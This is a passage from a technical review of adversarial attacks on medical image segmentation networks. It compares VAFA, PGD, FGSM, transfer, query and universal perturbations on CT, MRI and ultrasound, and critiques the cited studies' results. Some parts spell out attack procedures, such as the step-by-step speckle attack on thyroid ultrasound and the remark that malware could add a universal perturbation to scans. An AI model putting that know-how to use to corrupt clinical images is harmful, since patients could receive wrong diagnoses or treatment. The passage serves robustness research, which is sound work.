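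With a table value of 20, for example, a coefficient of 9 becomes 9/20 = 0.45, which rounds to 0, so its pattern disappears from the patch. A coefficient of 47 becomes 2.35, which rounds to 2 and is multiplied back to 40. With a table value of 5, the same coefficients become 10 and 45. The attacker can change the coefficients only indirectly, by choosing the table values.

Ordinary rounding would stop the attack at step 6. The output of rounding stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Hanif and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation with a useful gradient.

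L_Dice is the soft Dice loss, and L_SSIM is 1 minus the average structural similarity between the original and altered patches. According to the paper's supplement, subtracting L_SSIM improves the perceptual similarity of the altered scans and slightly weakens the attack.

### Results on abdominal CT

Hanif and colleagues tested VAFA on the BTCV scans, which they call Synapse, using 18 for training and 12 for testing. The table shows their results for the UNETR network. VAFA worked on patches 32 voxels wide. The PGD budgets are on a 0–255 scale, and a higher LPIPS means that the altered scan looks more like the original.

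| Attack | Dice | HD95 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 14.0 | – |
| PGD, budget 4 | 62.7 | 40.4 | 98.9 |
| PGD, budget 8 | 50.8 | 64.5 | 95.3 |
| VAFA, q_max 20 | 32.2 | 57.6 | 97.5 |
| VAFA, q_max 30 | 29.8 | 59.9 | 96.9 |

Both VAFA settings left far less overlap than PGD did at its larger budget, and they altered the scans less, as measured by LPIPS. But PGD at that budget displaced the boundaries more, as measured by HD95. On a second network, UNETR++, PGD with a budget of 8 lowered the Dice score from 84.7 to 67.1, and VAFA with a cap of 30 lowered it to 39.3.

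These averages include the background. If they also cover all 13 BTCV organs, and the background still scores at least 95, a mean of 32.2 corresponds to an average of about 27 for the organs alone. The same correction applies to PGD, so it does not change which attack did more damage.

### Patch size and the cap on the table

Two settings control most of VAFA's strength. Hanif and colleagues varied the patch width with the cap fixed at 20, and the cap with the patch width apparently fixed at 8:

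| Patch width | Dice | LPIPS | q_max | Dice | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.5 | 98.9 | 10 | 66.0 | 99.1 |
| 8 | 56.2 | 98.7 | 20 | 56.2 | 98.7 |
| 16 | 41.3 | 98.1 | 30 | 51.0 | 98.3 |
| 32 | 32.4 | 97.5 | 40 | 49.6 | 97.9 |
| 48 | 28.2 | 97.2 | 60 | 48.8 | 96.6 |
| 96 | 28.1 | 96.5 | 80 | 48.8 | 94.5 |

Patch width matters much more than the cap. Widening the patches from 8 to 32 voxels lowered the network's Dice score by another 24 points, while quadrupling the cap from 20 to 80 lowered it by about 7. Raising the cap beyond 40 made the scans look steadily less like the originals but hardly worsened the masks.

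Larger patches contain longer waves, which can change the contrast across a whole organ, and this probably accounts for much of the gain. The number of values the attacker can adjust stays the same, since a cube of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels has 884,736 table values whether it is divided into 1,728 small patches or treated as a single large one. The third dimension also helps. A 2D version that transformed each slice separately in 8 × 8 patches left a Dice score of 61.7, compared with 52.5 for the 3D version with patches of the same width. The 52.5 is lower than the 56.2 in the table for the same width and cap, probably because the attack ran without the similarity term.

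The published algorithm does not fully explain the effect of the cap. Each table value starts at 1 and changes by 1 per step, and the scan returned after 20 steps reflects 19 updates. No value can therefore exceed 20, so caps of 20 and 30 should give identical results. The paper lists 20 steps for both caps in its main comparison, yet the scores differ. The experiments probably used larger updates or more steps than the paper describes, so an attack reproduced from the text alone may be weaker.

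### Is the comparison with PGD fair?

VAFA sets no limit on the change to individual voxels. Its cap, q_max, limits the change to each DCT coefficient, but many small coefficient changes can add up at a single voxel. The cap does limit the average change. Rounding to the nearest multiple of the table value moves a coefficient by at most half that value, so if the DCT uses its standard scaling, which preserves the l2 norm, the root-mean-square change per voxel is at most q_max/2. On the 0–255 scale, that is 10 for a cap of 20 and 15 for a cap of 30, whereas PGD's budgets limit it to 4 and 8. VAFA's real changes are probably well below its limits, because rounding a small coefficient to zero changes it only by its own size, but the design does not guarantee that they stay within PGD's budgets.

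The two attacks therefore have to be compared using similarity scores instead of a common budget. Measured by LPIPS, their relative strength depends on how much they change the scan. PGD with a budget of 4 reduced the Dice score to 62.7 at an LPIPS of 98.9. VAFA with patches 4 voxels wide reduced it to 63.5 at the same LPIPS, so the two attacks were about equally strong. VAFA was stronger when both attacks altered the scan more. With a single patch covering the whole cube, it reduced the Dice score to 28.1 at an LPIPS of 96.5, while PGD with a budget of 8 reduced it to 50.8 at 95.3.

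VAFA's lead over PGD may be overstated for two reasons. First, VAFA optimises structural similarity and PGD does not, which may give VAFA an advantage on a related measure such as LPIPS. Second, PGD seems to have been poorly tuned. Its step size was 3 for a budget of 4, so a voxel could reach its limit in two steps and then had little room for fine correction. Twenty steps of PGD left UNETR at 62.7, and a single step of FGSM left it at 62.8. FGSM was the stronger attack on UNETR++, leaving it at 73.1, compared with 77.5 for PGD. Smaller steps might have narrowed the gap between PGD and VAFA.

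The choice of similarity measure can even reverse a comparison, as Dietrich and McShannon found with two attacks on thyroid ultrasound. One added speckle at the edge of the nodule, and the other altered the middle frequencies of the whole image. For the frequency attack, they used the Fourier transform, which also splits an image into waves, and added random noise to the waves' phases (the positions of their crests). This attack changed the image less than the speckle attack in l2 norm (5.0 against 5.9) and in its largest single-pixel change (0.09 against 0.27, with intensities from 0 to 1), but its SSIM was lower (0.82 against 0.94). It was also weaker, reducing the Dice score from 0.76 to 0.65, while the speckle attack reduced it to 0.47.

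A fairer test of VAFA would run VAFA and PGD at several strengths, tune PGD's step size, and check whether radiologists can pick out the altered scans.

### Where PGD does more damage

Malik and colleagues also ran VAFA, with a cap of 30 and patches 32 voxels wide, on the six networks and four datasets they attacked with PGD. VAFA reduced overlap more than PGD on both sets of abdominal CT scans but less on the other two datasets. The table gives averages over the six networks.

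| Dataset | Dice lost, PGD | Dice lost, VAFA | HD95 rise, PGD | HD95 rise, VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal CT) | 41.3 | 56.2 | 74.8 | 64.8 |
| AbdomenCT-1k (abdominal CT) | 47.9 | 58.7 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| ACDC (cardiac MRI) | 61.5 | 33.0 | 28.2 | 17.2 |
| Hecktor (head and neck tumours) | 38.9 | 26.7 | 64.4 | 23.5 |

Even on abdominal CT, whether VAFA did more damage than PGD depended on the network. SegResNet lost slightly more to PGD on both datasets (60.7 points against 58.8 on BTCV). VAFA had its largest advantage against SwinUNETR on BTCV, where it did more than twice as much damage as PGD.

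On cardiac MRI, VAFA was worse than PGD by both criteria, doing about half as much damage and producing scans with a lower LPIPS. On the other datasets, its scans generally looked closer to the originals than PGD's did, and Malik and colleagues suggest that a higher cap could make VAFA stronger at a similar LPIPS. Raising the cap is unlikely to help on cardiac MRI, where the six networks' average Dice score was 51.1 with a cap of 20 and 51.2 with a cap of 30.

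The tumour results may understate PGD's lead. Under PGD, all six networks scored between 33.0 and 34.9. A network that segmented the background perfectly but missed both kinds of tumour entirely would average 33.3 across the three classes. If Malik and colleagues included the background in their averages, as Hanif and colleagues did, then PGD removed nearly all overlap between the predicted and true tumours and could not have lowered the score much further. In that case, assuming a near-perfect background score, the tumour classes would have averaged about 60 on unaltered scans, 20 under VAFA and 1 under PGD.

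The size of VAFA's advantage on BTCV is also uncertain. The six networks averaged 54.5 under VAFA with a cap of 20, almost the same as under PGD with a budget of 4/255 (55.5), but only 20.9 under VAFA with a cap of 30. On AbdomenCT-1k, which shows the same part of the body, they averaged 19.6 with a cap of 20 and 19.2 with a cap of 30. This difference between the datasets suggests that some other setting, perhaps the patch size, also changed between the BTCV runs.

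### The damage from low frequencies

Adversarial perturbations often look like fine grain, because the sign of the gradient can flip from one voxel to the next. Studies of photographs have accordingly linked the harm to high frequencies. Malik and colleagues found the opposite for VAFA. They took the difference between the attacked and original scans, kept only one band of its frequencies, added this back to the original scan and ran the network again:

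x′_band = x + IDCT(DCT(x′ − x) ⊙ M).

Here IDCT is the inverse transform, and the filter M is 1 for the frequencies to keep and 0 for the rest. The low bands contained the lowest 8, 16 or 32 frequencies in each direction. For a cube 96 voxels wide, they make up about 0.06%, 0.5% and 3.7% of all coefficients. On all six networks, the low bands caused most of VAFA's damage.

The bands overlap, which limits how precisely the experiment can locate the harmful frequencies. The "mid" band runs from 16 to 48 and the "high" band from 16 to 96, so the high band contains the mid band. The widest low band overlaps both. The clearest contrast is between the lowest 16 frequencies and everything above them.

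VAFA's design probably explains part of the result. Rounding can change a coefficient by no more than its own size, so the attack can change the small coefficients at high frequencies only slightly, while it can change the large ones at low frequencies by up to half the table value. Such an attack would tend to act through low frequencies even on a network that was equally sensitive to all frequencies. PGD has no such restriction, and its damage was less concentrated at low frequencies. Low frequencies mattered for the voxel attacks too, but the high-frequency components of those attacks also lowered the scores noticeably on AbdomenCT-1k and cardiac MRI.

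The low-frequency changes may also be related to how well VAFA's perturbations transfer from one network to another, since PGD's transfer poorly.

### Later evidence on which frequencies matter

Studies from 2025 and 2026 give more mixed results, although the four discussed in this section did not repeat the band-by-band test on 3D scans. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest counter-evidence in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*. They used SSAH, an attack that concentrates its changes in the high frequencies, on networks that outline lung nodules in small 2D CT crops. SSAH cut a U-Net's Dice score from 86.7 to 35.3, while PGD under an l-infinity budget cut it to 37.6. SSAH left a lower score than PGD on six of the seven comparison networks, in one case by only 0.1 points. The paper's text attributes these results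 to thyroid ultrasound, but the table's caption and matching figures elsewhere in the paper indicate lung nodules.

High-frequency changes can therefore ruin a medical segmentation mask when the attacker designs them to do so. This is compatible with Malik's result because that result concerns the parts of a perturbation that VAFA had already chosen. The tasks also differ, since a nodule in a tight crop has a small outline that depends on fine detail. Lu and colleagues describe PGD's budget only as "standard", so the near-tie between the two attacks is weak evidence of their relative strength.

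Lu and colleagues also removed individual frequency bands from a filtered copy of the image inside their own network. Clean Dice scores stayed between 86.6 and 87.3 whichever band they removed. These scores do not establish which frequencies the network needs, because it adds the filtered copy to features from the unfiltered image and so always had access to the missing frequencies.

The frequencies that do the most harm may depend on how a network was trained. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) swapped frequency components between original and attacked images from CIFAR-10, a classification dataset of tiny photographs. Middle and high frequencies did most of the harm to networks with ordinary training, while low and middle frequencies did most of the harm to adversarially trained ones. Malik's networks also had ordinary training, but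 VAFA harmed them mainly through low frequencies. The pattern from classification evidently does not carry over unchanged to VAFA on medical volumes. The scans, the task or the attack could explain the difference.

A network's fragility also depends on the dataset. *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (2026) altered the frequency content of the features inside trained networks, rather than of the input image. It tested three architectures on two datasets, CVC (colonoscopy images of polyps) and ISIC (photographs of skin lesions), and every architecture was far more fragile on CVC. Convolutional networks were most sensitive at the second or third block of the encoder, and state-space networks at the first or second stage.

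On CVC, networks whose features naturally contained more high-frequency energy tended to be less fragile, but this did not hold across both datasets. Training with altered Fourier components made the networks more robust to frequency changes in the input image, but their internal features remained fragile. These interventions were not adversarial attacks, so they cannot show how much VAFA would damage the same networks.

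## Attacks without access to the network

Outsiders rarely have the weights of a commercial segmentation product, so they must usually rely on transfer attacks, query attacks or a single perturbation prepared in advance and added to every scan. Researchers have tested transfer attacks on 3D scans in some detail, but the evidence on the other two comes mostly from 2D images.

### Why perturbations overfit the surrogate

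A white-box attack works because it changes every voxel according to the sign of the target network's gradient. An attacker using a surrogate network has to take the signs from the surrogate's gradient instead. Suppose the target's gradient has the same size at every voxel, and the two gradients have the same sign at a share p of the voxels. The changes at those voxels raise the target's loss and the changes at the others lower it, so the attack keeps a fraction 2p − 1 of its white-box effect. If the signs match at 55% of the voxels, the attack keeps 10% of that effect.

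Extra PGD steps can make this agreement worse. The first gradient describes how the surrogate responds to the original scan, and a second network trained for the same task may respond similarly. Later gradients describe how the surrogate responds to a scan that the attack has already altered, and that response probably depends more on the surrogate's particular weights. Extra steps can therefore make PGD more effective against the surrogate without making it more effective against other networks. Malik and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a network that memorises its training examples.

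In experiments on BTCV with a U-Net as the surrogate, PGD lowered the U-Net's Dice score by 43.7 points and single-step FGSM lowered it by 26.2. FGSM did more damage to the other five networks, lowering their scores by an average of 3.4 points, compared with 1.3 for PGD. This pattern, with PGD stronger on the surrogate and FGSM stronger on the other networks, appeared for 22 of the 24 combinations of surrogate and dataset.

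Overfitting may not fully explain FGSM's advantage, some of which could come from its larger perturbations. FGSM moves almost every voxel by the full budget, while PGD can leave many voxels closer to their original values. FGSM also generally changed the scans most, as measured by LPIPS. A comparison at equal l2 norm would help to separate the two effects.

### Six networks attacking one another

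Malik and colleagues used each of their six networks in turn as the surrogate for attacking the other five. The table gives the average Dice points the targets lost, first with U-Net as the surrogate and then over all six surrogates (calculated from the paper's averages). FGSM and PGD had a budget of 8/255, and VAFA, which coarsens a scan's frequency coefficients, had a cap of 30.

| Dataset | U-Net: FGSM | U-Net: PGD | U-Net: VAFA | All: FGSM | All: PGD | All: VAFA |
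|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal CT) | 3.4 | 1.3 | 43.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 40.8 |
| AbdomenCT-1k (abdominal CT) | 6.4 | 2.9 | 49.1 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 45.7 |
| ACDC (cardiac MRI) | 3.7 | 2.0 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 25.7 |
| Hecktor (head and neck tumours) | 12.7 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 14.1 | 11.6 | 8.4 |

On abdominal CT, VAFA is far more effective than the voxel attacks. PGD with a U-Net surrogate did little more harm on BTCV than random noise, which lowered the score by 0.7 points. It raised HD95 by only 1.0, compared with 40.4 for VAFA. Averaged over all surrogates, VAFA kept 73% to 78% of its white-box effect on the two abdominal datasets and on cardiac MRI, while PGD kept 6% to 10%.

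The exception is tumour segmentation on Hecktor, where VAFA and PGD both kept about 30% of their white-box effect, much less than usual for VAFA and much more than usual for PGD. Malik and colleagues describe a general lack of transferability on this dataset, but only the VAFA results fit that description. FGSM and PGD transferred better there than on any of the other three datasets. In the most extreme case, PGD examples computed on UMamba-B lowered SegResNet's score by 25.1 points.

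In the three organ datasets, frequency attacks transfer and voxel attacks do not. Two of these datasets show the same part of the body, and the third shows the heart. This result should not be extended to tumours. The difference may be due to training time, since the Hecktor networks trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and all the others for 5,000. Networks might have more similar gradients early in training, before they converge to different solutions. The difference could also arise because Hecktor combines CT with PET, or because a tumour's shape and position are less predictable than a liver's. The study was not designed to separate these explanations.

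VAFA's results on BTCV also depend heavily on its settings. With the U-Net as surrogate, the average loss was about 11 points at a cap of 20 and 43 at a cap of 30. With UMamba-E, it was 2.5 and 31.6. On AbdomenCT-1k, lowering the cap made almost no difference (49.4 against 49.1 for the U-Net). The white-box results have the same inconsistency, and some unreported difference between the BTCV runs could explain both. Even the weaker runs did more damage than PGD at its smaller budget of 4/255, which lowered the targets' scores by about half a point with the U-Net as surrogate.

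### Is VAFA exploiting the surrogate at all?

VAFA perturbations sometimes harmed other networks more than the surrogate they were computed on, although a perturbation fitted to its surrogate should harm that network most. When Malik and colleagues computed the perturbation on the U-Net with BTCV scans, the U-Net lost 56.2 points and UMamba-E lost 57.7. When they computed it on UNETR with cardiac MRI, UNETR lost 27.0 points and the U-Net lost 32.9.

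Malik and colleagues suggest that frequency changes affect patterns that many networks rely on. Alternatively, VAFA may degrade the scan so much that any network would struggle, whichever coefficients it coarsened. To settle this, one could fill the quantisation tables with random values, matched in size to VAFA's, and run the same six networks. If the scores fell nearly as far, the surrogate's gradient would be contributing little, and the attack would in effect be a test of image compression. The study's only random control was Gaussian noise, which does not remove information from the scan in the same way.

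### Shared data and shared weights

The attacker in this study had several advantages that a real one might lack. The surrogate and target networks were trained on the same dataset, with the same intensity scaling, cube size and augmentations. The attack also used the scan's true mask, although an attacker without one could use the surrogate's prediction instead. Companies usually keep their training scans private, so these results are probably towards the upper end of what a given attack can achieve.

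Voxel attacks have been even less effective without shared data. In *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022) used FGSM and PGD attacks prepared on an unrelated dataset against a U-Net that outlines cell nuclei in microscope images. The U-Net's IoU was 75.2% on unaltered images, and PGD never lowered it by more than 1.2 points, even with a budget of 0.09, nearly three times 8/255. FGSM needed a budget of 0.12 to lower it to 71.9%, and at that budget the images' SSIM was only 0.42.

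Developers now often adapt a large public network to their own scans, a process called fine-tuning. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested how much access to the public network helps an attacker who has no access to the fine-tuned one. Their surrogate was the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public network trained mostly on photographs, and one of their targets was a version of SAM fine-tuned on abdominal CT. Fine-tuning had added small adjustments to SAM's image encoder and retrained its decoder from scratch. The attacker knew neither the medical task nor its data.

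One attack targets the features that the public encoder passes to the target's decoder, so it needs no access to the decoder itself. It looks for a perturbation that moves these features as far as possible from those of the original image. Using momentum-iterative FGSM, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps, the attack lowered the medical network's Dice score from 81.9 to 40.8 in ten steps. The perturbation budget was 10, apparently on the 0–255 scale.

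Xia and colleagues then addressed the mismatch between the two encoders. By the chain rule, an encoder's gradient is a product of factors, one for each of its m layers. Fine-tuning adds an unknown term to every factor, so the gradient of the public encoder points in a somewhat wrong direction. Their attack imitates the unknown terms with random numbers. If dᵢ is the difference between the attacked and the original features after layer i, and rᵢ is random noise, the attack maximises the size of

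d_m + (1/(m − 1)) · Σ rᵢdᵢ,

where the sum runs over the earlier layers. This favours perturbations that still work when the layers change slightly. Adding it to the momentum attack reduced the Dice score to 6.3. With a precomputed starting perturbation as well, the score fell to 5.2.

PGD barely transferred on abdominal CT between Malik's networks, which shared training data but not weights. In Xia's study, where the networks shared weights but not the medical data, an iterative voxel attack halved the Dice score. The attacks in the two studies were also designed to change different things, so weights may not explain the entire gap. But keeping its scans private gives a hospital limited protection if anyone can download the network its software was built from.

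### Removing detail without a surrogate

Maliamanis and colleagues also proposed an attack that needs no surrogate and no queries. It describes an image by its moments, which measure how much of each polynomial in a fixed set the image contains. The polynomials play the same role as the waves in the DCT. Low orders capture the broad layout, and high orders capture fine detail. The attacker chooses a maximum order K, computes the moments up to that order in each direction and rebuilds the image from those alone.

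For the nuclei images, which measure 256 × 256 pixels, a limit of K = 80 keeps 81 × 81 moments, or 10% of the total. The results were as follows:

| Change to the image | SSIM (%) | IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75.2 |
| Moments up to order 200 | 92.2 | 74.4 |
| Moments up to order 80 | 89.0 | 69.7 |
| Moments up to order 40 | 74.2 | 57.6 |
| FGSM, budget 0.07 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| Square Attack, budget 0.1 | 65.0 | 72.3 |

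Maliamanis and colleagues conclude that their attack is clearly superior for segmentation, but their comparison is weaker than it looks. The FGSM and PGD perturbations came from an unrelated dataset, so they had little chance of working. SSIM, a measure of image similarity, can also fall more for faint noise on a smooth background than for a loss of sharpness.

The attack also does not adapt to the network, or to anything about the image except its size. Discarding the high orders resembles blurring, and comparing it with an ordinary blur would show whether the polynomials matter. The result is better read as a measure of how much fine detail the network needs than as an adversarial attack in the usual sense. It also supports the suspicion about VAFA, because it shows that removing information can ruin a mask even when no gradient guides the removal.

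### Searching by query

In a query attack, the attacker can see small improvements if the network returns probabilities, but many small changes to the image have no visible effect if it returns only the finished mask. Xia and colleagues note that such attacks typically need thousands of queries, which makes them slow and conspicuous.

Estimating the gradient by slightly changing one voxel at a time would take 884,736 queries for a cube of 96 × 96 × 96 voxels, plus one for the original. Random search avoids estimating the gradient. Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, alters random blocks of the image and keeps the changes that make the network's output worse. It moves the pixels in each block to the limit of the budget, +ε or −ε from their original values. The blocks usually shrink as the search goes on.

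Square Attack uses the full budget in every block, so each query tests a substantial change. But it lowered the nuclei network's IoU by only 2.9 points, even with more than three times the usual budget.

Segmentation makes the search harder because different regions can need different changes. *SegPAR* (2026) addresses this for general image segmentation with an attack that alters only a few pixels and uses only the predicted labels. Its predecessor, RFPAR, concentrated its queries on a few regions that were easy to corrupt. SegPAR organises the search by class so that an easy class does not use up the query budget. Attacks that aim at a chosen mask still usually rely on surrogates. *Query-Only Prompt-Agnostic Attacks on Visual In-Context Learning* (2026) describes one that needs no surrogate, but the networks it attacks learn a task from example images supplied with each request.

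No comparable query attack on 3D medical networks seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The amount of computation is one likely obstacle, as it was for the 3D version of Square Attack. At the settings Malik and colleagues used, a region of 512 × 512 × 96 voxels must be split into 100 overlapping cubes if the software does not shrink the scan first. A modest search of 500 queries would then take 50,000 passes through the network. It is unknown whether 3D networks resist query attacks or are just slow to test.

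### Two attacks on thyroid ultrasound

An attacker can shrink the search by using what is known about the images. Dietrich and McShannon did this for ultrasound with two attacks that vary a handful of settings instead of thousands of pixels. They attacked a U-Net trained on video clips of thyroid nodules, scaled to 256 × 256 pixels, and tested one image for each of 31 test nodules. The attacker could see only the predicted mask and had 500 queries per nodule, in 50 rounds of 10 candidates.

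Ultrasound images contain speckle, a grainy pattern that scales with the brightness of the signal. The first attack adds more of it where the network is drawing its boundary:

1. Query the network and measure every pixel's distance from the edge of the predicted mask.
2. Give each pixel a weight w that peaks at a randomly chosen distance from the edge, between 0 and 15 pixels, and falls off over a random width.
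3. Generate noise n with the statistical distribution of speckle, smooth it slightly and centre it on zero.
4. Multiply each pixel by about 1 + a · w · n, where a is a random strength between 0.03 and 0.20, and clip the result to the valid range.
5. Query the network again and compare the new mask with the true one.

The second attack disturbs the phases of the image's middle frequencies, which carry much of the tissue texture. It varies the frequency band and the strength of the disturbance at random. The waves that make up the image keep largely the same amplitudes, but their crests line up differently, which rearranges the texture.

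| | Unaltered | Speckle attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HD95 (pixels) | 32.9 | 47.6 | 40.9 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Precision is the share of the predicted nodule that is correct, and recall is the share of the true nodule that the network found. The speckle attack lowered both by similar amounts, so the network missed nodule tissue and marked healthy tissue as nodule. Dice fell by a mean of 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.36), but individual losses ranged from 0.04, where the outline hardly moved, to 0.78, where it almost disappeared.

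The speckle attack's largest pixel change (0.27) is nearly nine times the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255, and the frequency attack's (0.09) is nearly three times. But the speckle attack's l2 norm of 5.9 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.023 per pixel, less than the 0.031 that FGSM would make at every pixel with a limit of 8/255. The speckle attack concentrates its changes in a narrow band, where real speckle might hide them. Dietrich and McShannon judged visibility by similarity scores and by eye, and did not test whether sonographers would notice the changes.

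The design limits the conclusions in two ways. The attacker scored each candidate against the radiologist's outline, which a real attacker would seldom have. The network's mask for the unaltered image could replace it, but where that mask is wrong, the search would proceed differently. The paper also reports no result for a single random draw of speckle, so readers cannot tell how much damage came from the search and how much any speckle added near the edge would have caused. This matters for clinical use because noisy images occur without an attacker.

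The study covers only one dataset and one U-Net, and an attacker allowed more queries might do more harm. Simple filtering undid about a third of the damage from the speckle attack, but the attacker had not planned for the filter.

### One perturbation for every scan

A universal perturbation moves all the computation to before the attack. The attacker looks for one pattern δ that raises the average loss over a whole collection of images,

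maximise over δ: the mean of J(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

and afterwards adds the same δ to any new image. *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which repeatedly passes gradients from many training images back to a shared perturbation. Computing δ requires a network, but using it requires no gradient and no query. Malware on a scanner or an image server could apply it with a single addition per voxel.

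Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, found barely visible patterns that made a network predict nearly the same mask for any input. Another pattern removed one class, such as pedestrians, and left the rest of the mask mostly unchanged. A medical equivalent would erase tumours but leave the organs in place, which someone reading the scan might find harder to spot than a ruined mask. Some methods need no training data, and *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists one, GD-UAP, that works against segmentation.

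Work on segmentation has continued, but outside medicine. In *PB-UAP*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2024) still described research on universal perturbations for segmentation as limited. Their attack combines changes to pixels with changes to low frequencies. Two later attacks, *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) and *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026), target successors of SAM. *Vanish into Thin Air* notes that its perturbations may not carry over to conventional segmentation networks, which assign named labels.

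The medical evidence concerns classifiers. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, found seven network designs vulnerable to universal attacks when classifying skin cancer, diabetic eye disease and pneumonia. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, then showed that an attacker could find the patterns used in these attacks by hill climbing, which tries small changes to a pattern and keeps those that worsen the classifier's output. The attacker may not need medical images either. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that patterns computed from photographs fooled medical classifiers whose training had started from a network trained on photographs.

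Nobody appears to have published a universal perturbation for CT or MRI segmentation. The nearest result is a starting perturbation that Xia and colleagues computed on SAM from 20,000 photographs. Adding it to the momentum attack lowered the Dice score on abdominal CT from 40.8 to 37.5. This gain is small, and the effect of the starting perturbation alone is unknown because the attack still adjusted it to each image.

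A 3D version would also have to work across the overlapping cubes in which software processes a scan, because a pattern fitted to one cube would be misaligned in the next. If the cubes are 96 voxels wide and overlap by half, a pattern that repeats every 48 voxels would line up with nearly all of them. The attacker would have to know the cube size and where the first cube starts, or find a pattern that works at any offset.

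## Whether some architectures resist better than others

Evidence is mixed on whether a hospital could gain protection from attacks by choosing one network design over another. On abdominal CT, networks with transformer layers kept more of their accuracy under attack than purely convolutional ones. The advantage almost disappeared on cardiac MRI and on head and neck tumours, and a study of breast ultrasound found the reverse.

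### Six networks compared

The most detailed ranking comes from Malik and colleagues, who averaged each network's drop in score over four full-access attacks (FGSM, PGD, CosPGD and VAFA) and four datasets. The table adds each network's average clean score and the share of that score lost under attack, both calculated from the paper's figures.

| Network | Type | Clean Dice | Dice points lost | Share lost (%) |
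|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNETR | Transformer | 73.2 | 34.2 | 47 |
| SwinUNETR | Transformer | 78.3 | 36.5 | 47 |
| UMamba-E | State-space | 77.1 | 42.4 | 55 |
| U-Net | Convolutional | 78.0 | 42.5 | 55 |
| UMamba-B | State-space | 80.3 | 43.8 | 55 |
| SegResNet | Convolutional | 81.5 | 47.0 | 58 |

SwinUNETR kept the highest Dice score under attack, averaging 41.8, compared with 39.0 for UNETR and 34.5 to 36.5 for the other four. UNETR lost the fewest points, but it also had the lowest clean score, and its loss as a share of that score was no smaller than SwinUNETR's. PGD and CosPGD gave nearly identical results in this study, so the averages in effect count one attack twice.

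Under full access, SegResNet lost more Dice than either of the two Mamba (state-space) networks, which the paper's abstract wrongly calls the most vulnerable. SegResNet also had the largest average rise in HD95 of the six networks, at 53.0, after correcting an error in the paper. The paper gives two conflicting figures for SegResNet's rise under CosPGD on BTCV, 18.6 and 88.6. The appendix lists its HD95 in that test as 96.7, up from 8.1 on clean scans, so 88.6 must be the right figure. Using 18.6 lowers SegResNet's average to 48.6 and makes UMamba-B look worst, at 51.8.

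The abstract's claim fits the transfer-attack results better, though not on every dataset. VAFA perturbations computed on the other five networks lowered UMamba-B's score by an average of 48 points on BTCV and UMamba-E's by 55, and lowered both by 57 on AbdomenCT-1k. No other network lost as much on either dataset. On cardiac MRI, the U-Net lost the most (33 points). SegResNet lost the least (17), although it had lost more than any other network to PGD on the same scans under full access, so a network that resists one kind of attacker may still be vulnerable to another.

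### Where the transformers' lead comes from

The averages hide large differences between datasets. This table gives the share of the clean Dice score that full-access PGD removed, in per cent:

| Network | BTCV | AbdomenCT-1k | ACDC (cardiac MRI) | Hecktor (tumours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNETR | 34 | 37 | 71 | 52 |
| SwinUNETR | 30 | 41 | 74 | 52 |
| U-Net | 58 | 62 | 75 | 54 |
| UMamba-E | 62 | 70 | 69 | 53 |
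| UMamba-B | 62 | 78 | 72 | 53 |
| SegResNet | 75 | 78 | 77 | 56 |

On BTCV, UNETR lost 24.5 of its 72.5 points and SegResNet lost 60.7 of its 80.8. The different starting scores don't account for a gap that large. On the other two datasets there is hardly any gap.

The attack may have been too strong to separate the networks on cardiac MRI, where all six ended between 20.4 and 25.0. If the average includes the background, a network that got the background perfectly right and everything else wrong would score 25. UNETR lost the fewest points on this dataset mainly because it started lowest. Halving the perturbation budget to 4/255 barely separated the networks further. Scores still lay between 22 and 30, and the two Mamba networks then kept the most. A fair ranking on cardiac MRI would need a much smaller budget.

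The transformers' lead on abdominal CT may also be partly an artefact, because PGD gained so little over a single step against them. On BTCV, going from one step of FGSM to 20 steps of PGD raised UNETR's loss from 21.6 to 24.5 points and SwinUNETR's from 19.3 to 23.1, while SegResNet's rose from 20.9 to 60.7. Either the transformers' masks are more stable on these scans, or PGD missed damaging perturbations that a better-tuned attack would have found. The VAFA results suggest the second explanation, since that attack removed 63% of UNETR's score on BTCV and 69% of SwinUNETR's, not far below SegResNet's 73%. Transformer layers also don't block iterative attacks in general, since on cardiac MRI the extra steps raised SwinUNETR's loss from 28.1 to 62.5 points. Running AutoPGD or an ensemble of segmentation attacks such as SEA on the abdominal networks would help to show which explanation is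 right.

The comparison also rests on one reported network per design and dataset. Networks of the same design can differ when training starts from different random weights, so small gaps in these tables may come only from that variation. Even if the lead were entirely real, it would be of limited use to a clinic, because PGD still lowered SwinUNETR from 78 to about 55 on BTCV, which is far too low for planning an operation.

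### The opposite result on breast ultrasound

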